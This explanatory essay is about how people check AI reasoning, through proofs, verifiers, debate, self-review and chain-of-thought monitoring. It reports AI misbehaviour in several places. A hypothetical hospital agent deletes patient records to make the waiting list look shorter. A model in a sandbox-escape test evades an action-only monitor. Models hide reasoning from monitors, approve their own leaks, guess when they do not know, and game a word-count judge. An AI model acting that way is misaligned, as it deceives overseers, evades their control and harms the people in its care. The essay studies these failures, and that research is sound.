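The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and can observe only the speaker's behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the interpreter's problem as solving for the speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings, which can't be worked out one at a time. If the speaker points at a rabbit and says a word that the interpreter has taken to mean "dog", the speaker may have made a mistake, or the interpreter may have misunderstood the word.

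Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, which is to choose the meanings that make the speaker's beliefs mostly true and consistent. He thought an interpreter had to do this, because otherwise any set of meanings would fit the speaker's behaviour if the interpreter attributed strange enough beliefs to the speaker.

Interpreting an agent's beliefs charitably can undermine a sanity check. Suppose the hospital agent deletes every record and announces that the waiting list is empty. Its belief is wildly false if "waiting list" means the people waiting, but true if it means the open rows. A charitable interpretation would use the second meaning because it makes the belief true. A checker that always chose meanings this way could turn each absurd belief into a sensible belief about something else. If it then reported that the agent's beliefs were mostly reasonable, it would only be repeating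 its starting assumption.

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity can still find particular mistakes. If the agent has used "patient", "treated" and "appointment" correctly in thousands of other cases, the interpreter can hold those meanings fixed and conclude that the agent is wrong this time. But charity rules out concluding that a system has clear concepts and is wrong about nearly everything. This restriction is usually acceptable for checks on plans, because most of them look for a single bad belief among many good ones. It is a greater problem when a system's concepts are unfamiliar throughout, because there may be few shared meanings to hold fixed.

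A checker also has evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacked. The philosopher David Lewis posed the same problem but started from all the physical facts about the speaker, and Chalmers notes that this version can make use of a network's internal mechanisms. Researchers can alter a representation and see what changes. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed. If it had stayed the same, that would have counted against their interpretation. Šekrst and Geld treat this experiment as the best available standard because the test doesn't depend on the explanation being tested.

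Researchers can test the text from an autoencoder in a similar way. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

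That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers also tried to change something the model supposedly believed. According to the model's instructions, even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the text from the autoencoder and altered the activations to match. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than when they added a random pattern.

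The hospital could run an experiment like this on a test copy of its agent. Its engineers would delete the record of a simulated patient who still needed treatment and see whether the agent's quantity fell. They would then raise the quantity artificially. If the agent looked for an extra row in the table, the quantity probably stood for rows. If it tried to book another appointment, the quantity more likely stood for people.

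Even these experiments require some charity. To interpret the answer "Sacramento", a researcher has to assume that the later step from a state to its capital works. If that step were broken, swapping in California might produce nonsense, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the pattern had never stood for a state. But the researcher only has to assume that this one step works, not that the whole system is sane, and can test the step on other states.

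A more serious limitation is that several interpretations may predict the same result. Šekrst and Geld argue that the altered state in the reward experiment could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since each would respond to the edit in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that large networks often have several routes to the same output, so incompatible causal explanations can fit equally well, and that some causal methods produce explanations even for random networks. A wider range of experiments can rule out some interpretations if at least one experiment is one for which they predict different results.

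If the experiments show that the agent's "waiting list" stands for rows, the checker still needs to know that the manager meant people. The agent's network might not contain that fact.

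## Judging whether an argument is sound

Suppose the hospital agent wants to take a patient off the waiting list, and a checker can read its argument:

- Patients who have missed two appointments no longer want treatment.
- This patient has missed two appointments.
- Therefore this patient no longer wants treatment.

The checker needs only a rule of inference to confirm that the conclusion follows, because every argument of this form is valid. To judge the premises, it needs facts about this patient's appointments and about why patients stay away. It also needs a definition of "missed", since the hospital may have cancelled one of the appointments itself. It may also need relevant facts that the argument leaves out, such as that the hospital sent both letters to an old address.

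As written, the first premise is false, because some patients who miss two appointments still want treatment. If the agent changes "patients" to "most patients", the premise becomes believable, but the conclusion is then only probable, and the old address can overturn it. But adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, so a checker that is sure of a valid argument's premises can ignore everything the argument doesn't mention. This is a large part of why computers are so much better at checking mathematics than advice.

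### Checking an answer without following the argument

For some calculations, a checker needs only the definition of a correct answer. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a well-known example, a test of whether the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers, is correct. Each entry of the product AB is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in total. For n = 10,000, that is 10¹², or a trillion.

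Suppose a program returns an n × n matrix C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Freivalds' test picks a random column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the column it gets with C times r. If C is right, the two columns always agree. The test never multiplies one matrix by another, so each round takes at most 3n² multiplications.

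For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the test misses the error because the column containing it is multiplied by zero.

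At least half of the possible choices of r expose any given error. Suppose an entry in column j is wrong by d. The difference between the two sides in that row is then d times the jth number in r, plus a sum that doesn't depend on that number. If the difference is zero when the jth number is 0, it must be d when the jth number is 1, so the check misses the error for at most one of the two values.

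Twenty rounds therefore miss a wrong product less than one time in a million. For n = 10,000 they take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, under a hundredth of what the schoolbook method needs, and with exact arithmetic they never reject a correct product. Casting out nines also compares short summaries of the numbers, but it always misses swapped digits. Freivalds' test doesn't consistently miss any particular error, although a program that predicted r could return a wrong grid built to pass.

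Until recently nobody could rule out an undiscovered method that would multiply the grids in almost as few operations as it takes to check the result. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no such method exists, because the number of operations must grow as n to the power 9/4. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of the proof's computer-checkable version, which two checking programs accepted. OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for each size, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, but the computer-checkable version doesn't cover this figure, as Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If the figure is right, checking takes fewer multiplications than any method of computing the product needs once n passes about 1,300. For n = 10,000, every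 method would need at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, while one round of the test takes 300 million. One round is enough for a miss rate of one in a million if the numbers in r come from a range of a million values instead of just 0 and 1.

The test can't show whether these were the right grids to multiply. If an engineer enters the wrong measurements, the multiplication can still be correct.

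### Questioning a program and asking it for proof

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such tests in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker takes a program's answer to one question and may ask the program further questions. It accepts the answer if the program is correct on every input, and very probably reports a fault if this particular answer is wrong. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker's own work to take less time than any correct program would, so that the checker couldn't be a second copy of the program with the same bug.

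One example compares two network diagrams, A and B, such as rail maps with the station names removed. The program reports that the networks are different, meaning that no matching of their stations makes them identical. With 20 stations there are more than two billion billion possible matchings, too many for the checker to try. Instead, the checker secretly picks one of the diagrams at random, shuffles its stations, and has the program report whether the result is the same network as A. If the networks differ, a correct program answers yes whenever the checker shuffled A and no whenever it shuffled B. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about which diagram it came from, so the program can only guess. Its chance of guessing right in all of 20 rounds is below one in a million.

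This checker detects a wrong answer by comparing it with the program's other answers. It doesn't assume the program is reliable, and it starts with no information about how the program works or what the right answer is. In principle a checker could question an AI the same way, but only on a task like this one, where the right answers to different questions tightly constrain one another.

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum apply the idea to trained models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). A model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that its answer to a particular question is correct, so they train a model to answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right. In one example, the model finds the largest number that divides both 212 and 159. It answers 53 and adds that 212 × 1 + 159 × (−1) = 53. The verifier confirms that 53 divides both numbers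 and that the equation is correct. The equation rules out a larger answer because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53.

The rest of this discussion applies "soundness" to arguments, but cryptographers use the word for a property of the verifier. *VRMaaS* (2026), a proposal for proving that a service ran the AI model it was supposed to run, gives the standard definitions. Soundness means that no prover, even one that tries to cheat, can get a false statement accepted except with negligible probability, so the verifier's miss rate is tiny. Completeness means that the verifier has a tiny false alarm rate, because it accepts a true statement from a prover that follows the rules, except with negligible probability. The 2024 method gets soundness from the verifier, which people design, but the model has to learn to be convincing. A badly trained model will therefore fail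 to prove some of its correct answers, but it won't get wrong ones accepted.

### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematicians have extended this division of labour to whole proofs. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write definitions and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, which are complete records of how each result follows from others. The kernel applies the rules of inference. For example, given a proof of P and a proof of "if P then Q", it confirms that the two Ps match and accepts Q. Because only the kernel has to be right, the proof can come from any source, including a model that guesses.

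On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at a line a second without stopping. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood it.

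Checking the proof took much less time than reading it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes and another in just over three, both on large computers. The proof's only unproved premises are Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is that an element can be picked from any non-empty collection, so judging the premises requires about as little factual knowledge as possible.

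The kernel might contain a mistake. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of a bug that affected the kernel's soundness, so the communities didn't rely on a single program. Volunteers ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, since no system of this kind can establish its own soundness without assumptions. A false proof would have had to pass every checker, and people had written the checkers separately, so shared mistakes are less likely than between two language models trained on the same text. The volunteers also ran these checks on an inert export of the proof, in case its source files contained code designed to interfere with them.

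Some checkers couldn't determine whether the proof was correct. Older versions of two couldn't handle one kind of definition in it, and another ran out of its allotted steps on five of the 175,187 files until Sutherland raised the limit. These failures weren't evidence against the proof, and a built-in check would also need to distinguish an argument that is wrong from one it can't assess.

### What the formal statement says

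A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, opens with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

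If the formal statement of a theorem were false, nobody could prove it, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. If someone stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean wrote n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a proof of that single case, which Leonhard Euler worked on in the 18th century, and the proof would be labeled as Fermat's Last Theorem.

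Mismatches of this sort turn up in real work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did. Maier describes a smaller gap in the result on matrices. The paper allows methods that use division, while the formal statement covers only addition, subtraction and multiplication. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions in most settings.

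The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case. Well before the proof existed, people had written its formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. The statement is a few lines long, and experts had examined it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, so he couldn't have altered the statement to fit his proof.

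Other statements are far longer. Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. A recent formal proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable, because a careless definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it means the proof and the statement support each other.

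For the hospital, someone would have to define "waiting", "missed" and "wants treatment" before a kernel could check the argument, and no library like Mathlib exists for hospital terms. A small mistake in any definition could let through a removal that the manager would have stopped.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Most plans come with informal arguments, and researchers disagree about whether judging such arguments is generally easier than coming up with them. If it is, a checker with modest abilities could oversee a much more capable AI.

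In June 2022 Yudkowsky argued that people can't inspect the output of a far more capable AI and tell whether its consequences will be good, because the output acts on a world that the AI understands better than they do. Later that month Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, called this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in almost every area of research and development, verifying good work is much easier than producing it.

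Factoring is the textbook example of a problem whose answer is much easier to check than to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks examples like this mislead because they are selected from NP, which is roughly the set of problems whose solutions are easy to check. People widely believe that solutions to these problems are often harder to find than to check. Wentworth offers a problem from outside NP. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

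Christiano answered that a checker doesn't have to accept every program. If he asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one he gets does, he can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato's *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* partly supports each side. It makes precise the popular belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking supplied ones. It also proves a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result about what no program can decide about other programs, and this version limits both tasks.

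Wentworth was more worried about an author who wants to deceive the checker. He said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He also thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that someone else's software is secure. Christiano agreed about software, because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he said a weakness is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, which other AI systems could do. If the explanation is unclear, they can run the attack and see whether it works.

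Christiano asked for an example of a weakness that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so the lack of known ones is weak evidence that they are rare. He pointed to jury trials, where lawyers explain the flaws in each other's cases and jurors still often judge badly. Christiano answered that researchers could look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to notice. He had also looked at some results of a contest for programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them.

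Christiano's argument seems to me stronger for software, where a checker can run an attack on a test copy of the program. Wentworth's seems stronger for plans whose harm nobody can safely demonstrate. For example, a checker can't delete a patient's referral to find out whether the patient suffers.

The hospital could use Christiano's approach by requiring evidence that is easy to check. For each removal, the agent would have to attach either a treatment record or the patient's written request. This would cause more false alarms, because the checker would reject some good removals that lacked paperwork. But the checker wouldn't have to infer from missed appointments what patients want.

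Wentworth accepts that people can safely delegate work whose important qualities are easy to verify, but he doubts that all important qualities are. He gives ergonomics as a typical example, since a chair may feel fine in the shop and cause back pain after months of use. He thinks formal verification doesn't remove the difficulty either, because specifying exactly what software should do can take as much work as writing it.

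Checking work in progress can also make it easier to produce. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves that even in very simple settings, a checker can make an intractable writing task tractable. This checker has to recognise whether an unfinished text can still be completed to meet the requirements. Few people could do that for half an argument, because they would have to know whether a good second half exists.

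### Long arguments with one bad step

Christiano's proposal depends on some helper being able to find the flaw. In 2020, after experiments in which people debated in front of a judge, Beth Barnes described a case where no helper can find it. A dishonest debater could support a false conclusion with a long chain of plausible steps, and the opponent knew that something was wrong but couldn't say where. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

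Checking a random sample of steps doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and the checker can examine only 50 at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the false one. A proof checker can examine every step because each takes almost no time, but each step of an informal argument may need its own investigation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules for debates between AI systems that partly solve this. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent. The result requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that slightly different estimates for the steps wouldn't reverse the conclusion. Many practical arguments are stable in this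 sense, but a long chain in which every step has to hold is not.

### Arguments without an agreed test

Comparisons between finding and checking also assume that somebody has defined a correct answer. Choosing the best refrigerator is hard because the buyer can't write down a formula that scores every refrigerator correctly. If she could, she could easily apply it to each model in the shop and pick the highest score.

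Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, regards philosophy as an extreme case of a field where arguments are hard to judge. Philosophers have no agreed test for whether an argument is sound, whereas mathematicians can check a proof in Lean and physicists can run an experiment. An argument may convince most experts for generations before someone thinks of a reply. In a 2019 essay, Dai compared philosophy to a debate with no last round, and to a computation that may keep revising its output and never signals that it has finished. Even if the computation has already reached the right answer, an observer can't tell that the output won't change again.

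Philosophers can show that two premises contradict each other, or that a word changed its meaning partway through an argument. Beyond that, a checker may have nothing to compare a premise with. Suppose an agent argues that a hospital should first treat the patients who have the most years left to live, because each operation will then do more good. The checker can test the survival figures and ask what "good" means. It can also confirm that the conclusion follows if someone adds the premise that the hospital should do as much good as possible. But careful people have disagreed for centuries about whether that premise is true.

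Dai worries that AI may speed up fields where results can be tested and leave the others behind. One reason to share this worry is that developers can test persuasion by measuring how many readers accept an argument. A model trained on that measure could learn to write more persuasive philosophical arguments without getting better at philosophy.

### Whether the written argument is the real one

People can trust Claude's Riemann proof without knowing how Claude found it, because the kernel checks the proof itself. Where a plan came from matters more when the argument for it is informal. An agent that has decided to shrink the list by any means could pick out patients with missed appointments and write a reasonable argument for removing each one. Those arguments would leave out the agent's real reason for choosing the plan, and a checker would find it only in the reasoning that produced the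 plan.

A model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. When Phan and colleagues planted errors in models' written reasoning, the models often gave the right final answer without correcting the errors in the text, so those answers can't have followed from the written steps.

A model sometimes has to write out part of its reasoning, because its fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute before it produces the next piece of text. On a long problem, it needs to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a plan is too complicated for the model to work out without writing, at least part of the real reasoning has to appear in the text. This gives less assurance when the model can solve harder problems without writing.

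That limit has risen quickly. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems differ from plans for a hospital. But if planning shows even a fraction of this improvement, a model could work out many simple plans without writing anything down.

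Researchers outside the institute had noticed the change earlier. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Taylor and colleagues at the institute conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

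Models can also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. In the institute's tests, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't measure how often models do this without being told to. Training can also reduce what the written reasoning reveals, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this might happen.

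The institute found that checking a model by its actions alone, without reading its text, is also getting harder. In one experiment that 凤凰网科技 describes, researchers told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

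Written reasoning is still useful to a checker despite these results. A model that writes "delete the records to lower the number" has revealed a harmful plan, whatever else it computed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that this kind of monitoring depends on, including that the monitor catches the harm, and argues that each known way for monitoring to fail breaks at least one of them. A suspicious passage is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. A model that can solve mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning, probably wouldn't need to write out the hospital agent's plan to delete the records, which takes three short sentences to state.

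## How well AI systems check their own work

A model that reviews its own work may repeat its mistakes, but several papers in 2023 reported that language models reasoned much better when they looked for mistakes in their answers and tried again.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the largest gains from self-review had come from the answer key. In those experiments, software compared each answer with the key and stopped the review as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. They repeated the reviews with and without the key. The table gives the percentage of right answers on school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

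| | First answer | After two reviews, no key | After up to two reviews, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The models could often produce a better answer, but they couldn't detect when an answer was already good. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a maths problem, it changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than it corrected a wrong one. The common-sense questions had plausible wrong options, and the prompt to look for problems may have biased the model towards one of them.

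Huang and colleagues also tested debates in which copies of a model criticised each other's answers. After nine responses, the copies were right on 83.0% of the maths problems. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, without any criticism, was right on 88.2%.

### Repeated reviews

All of those models are now obsolete. Newer ones sometimes benefit from reviewing their work. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tested eight models on six sets of maths, science and common-sense questions in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time and then judged its answer. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first bad step and restarted from just before it.

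The models' own verdicts had a miss rate of about 24% and a false alarm rate of about 25%. The process corrected 10.8% of the answers that were initially wrong and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how many of the first answers are right. If 700 of 1,000 are right, the process fixes about 32 and spoils about 27. If 900 are right, it fixes about 11 and spoils about 35. At these rates, reviewing spoils more answers than it fixes once a model is right more than about 73% of the time. The rates would probably change with a stronger model, but the same arithmetic helps explain why GPT-4 became less accurate on maths problems that it nearly always got right.

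Over repeated rounds, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised far fewer of the right ones. Part of this may be a selection effect, because a right answer leaves the process once the model recognises it, so the right answers that remain include many the model has already rejected. Whatever the cause, a rejection in a late round is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. If the hospital agent had to keep reviewing a good plan until it was satisfied, it might well end up with a worse one.

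Finding the faulty step matters too. In a comparison limited to answers already marked wrong against an answer key, a model reached the right answer 2.7 times as often when it restarted from a point before its first error as when it restarted with the error still in place. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to self-correction is still judging whether an answer is right.

### How much a checker adds

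A simpler arrangement leaves out the repairs. One model, the solver, answers a question, and a checker accepts or rejects the answer. After a rejection, the solver starts afresh, and this continues until the checker accepts something. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit with a quantity they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

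Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If a is the solver's accuracy, f the checker's false alarm rate and m its miss rate, then

precision = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m].

Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 665 right and 180 wrong, so 78.7% of the accepted answers are right, about 9 points more than without the checker. If the checker accepted only 20% of the wrong answers, it would accept 60 of them, and 91.7% of the accepted answers would be right, a gain of about 22 points.

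The share of correct verdicts is a poor substitute for measuring how much accuracy rises when only the accepted answers are kept. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right. One checker accepts all 70, along with 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Another rejects all 30 wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. Both give the correct verdict 85 times, but accuracy among the accepted answers rises by about 12 points with the first checker and 30 with the second.

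Verifier gain is an upper limit on improvement, because it assumes that a fresh attempt may turn out differently. A solver that makes the same mistake on a question every time won't improve, however often the checker rejects its answer. Still, verifier gain closely predicted the real improvement when Lu and colleagues ran the full procedure on 144 pairs of solver and checker, allowing up to ten attempts per question.

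### Checking itself, its relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models from seven families on nine sets of problems, which ranged from Sudoku to graduate-level science. A family is a group of related models of different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 3. Each checker judged its own answers, answers from others in its family, and answers from other families.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own work. They accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families.

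One reason is that checkers are more likely to accept answers that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions and found that models with more similar solutions accepted more of each other's wrong answers, even when the models came from different families. Plausibly, a model that is inclined to write a line of reasoning is also inclined to judge it correct.

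Another reason is that strong models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. An extra check then has fewer errors to find, and the model has already missed the ones that remain. But these phrases don't prove that a check took place. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that most such passages have little effect on the final answer.

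Gains also varied by the kind of problem, and were larger for logic and mathematics than for factual questions. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished Sudoku, but checking a claim about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as making it. Matrix products also gave smaller gains than Sudoku. Freivalds' test makes them easier to check than to compute, but it helps only if the checker uses it.

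The hospital agent would probably gain little from checking its claim that patients who miss two appointments no longer want treatment, because this is a claim about facts.

The largest models in the study had 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and today's leading models are much more capable. The results give no reason to expect that greater ability alone will make models good judges of their own answers, since the more capable models in the study tended to be worse at it.

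### Judging its own actions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied how agents rate actions they have just taken. They tested ten models on tasks such as fixing software and handling a company's email, and varied where the action appeared. In the baseline condition, a user's message presented the action in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same reply that contained it, or in its next reply.

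Running the program's tests showed which software fixes worked. Given one working fix and one failed fix, the model rated the working one higher 99% of the time in the baseline condition. This fell to 92% when it rated its own fix in its next reply and 89% when it did so in the same reply. Ratings rose more for failed fixes than for working ones, so they were least reliable for the fixes a checker most needs to catch.

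In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure fixes. In one version, a model was five times as likely to approve such a fix when the conversation presented it as the model's own. The most extreme shifts came in the email task, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared in its own earlier reply. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

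Models rated an action more leniently when it appeared in their own part of the conversation, and the effect was strongest when they had actually produced it. When the researchers put another model's code there, the bias often disappeared. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a fix made little difference, typically moving the average rating by less than half a point out of 10.

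This makes the problem easy to overlook. A developer who tests a self-check on stored examples from other models might measure the 99% and then get 89% in use. Letting the model reason more didn't reliably help either.

Copying the action into a new conversation avoids most of the bias with little overhead, and Claude Code's auto mode goes further by using a separate classifier. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so it isn't clear how large the bias is for an agent that has worked on a task for hours.

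The models in these experiments were too lenient, whereas those that Huang and colleagues studied abandoned right answers. The difference may come from what the models were asked to do. Asking a model to find problems pushes it towards rejecting its work, while asking it to rate something it has just done seems to push it towards approval. Neither request gives it new information about whether the work is good.

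### Recognising what it doesn't know

A model can also check itself before it answers, by judging whether it knows the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead of admitting that they don't know, on questions they can't answer correctly. In October and November 2026 it reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

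These figures are miss rates, which measure how often a model answers a question that it would get wrong, out of all such questions. They don't include the false alarm rate, which is how often a model declines a question that it would have got right. Each model also has its own set of questions that it can't answer, so the rates aren't quite comparable across models.

The range is still too wide to dismiss, and it doesn't follow general ability, since Astra is among the most capable models available. Scoring during training may explain part of it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Training under the first rule gives a model no reward for saying "I don't know", even if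 it can tell that it is probably wrong.

### Training a model to check

Developers can reward good checking directly. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The judging examples had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that approved everything would have been correct only half the time.

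The researchers then had each version judge solutions written by another model. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Parameters | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to solve problems didn't reliably make a model a better checker. The smallest model barely changed and the middle one got worse. Training to check helped all three, but for the largest model it was hardly better than training to solve.

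The models trained to check also became better at solving. Although they never earned a reward for a solution, on average they solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve. The largest used about a quarter as much text to do so. They were also better at recovering from errors the researchers had planted in their reasoning. This suggests learning to recognise a mistake helped them avoid wasted work.

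These results show that some models can learn to check themselves. But the models were small, and the training needed an answer key for every problem. To train the hospital agent this way, someone would have to work out which of thousands of its plans were good.

### Confessions

In December 2025 OpenAI published a method that has a model write a confession after it answers. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model judges the confession for honesty alone. If the first model cheated and admits it, it gets the reward for honesty and keeps any reward it got by cheating. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the method and gives further results.

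The method relies on honesty being easier than a convincing lie. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. The trick earns more reward on average. When the model is later asked to confess, it could deny the trick and again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But it could also point to the line of code that implements the trick, which the judge can easily confirm. If the judge accepts such a confession more than half the time, the model earns more reward on average by confessing.

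OpenAI tested confessions, in which a model reports whether it followed its instructions, using a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that weren't that long, and the judge became less able to detect failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Once a confession pointed out that a sentence was the wrong length, the judge could verify it.

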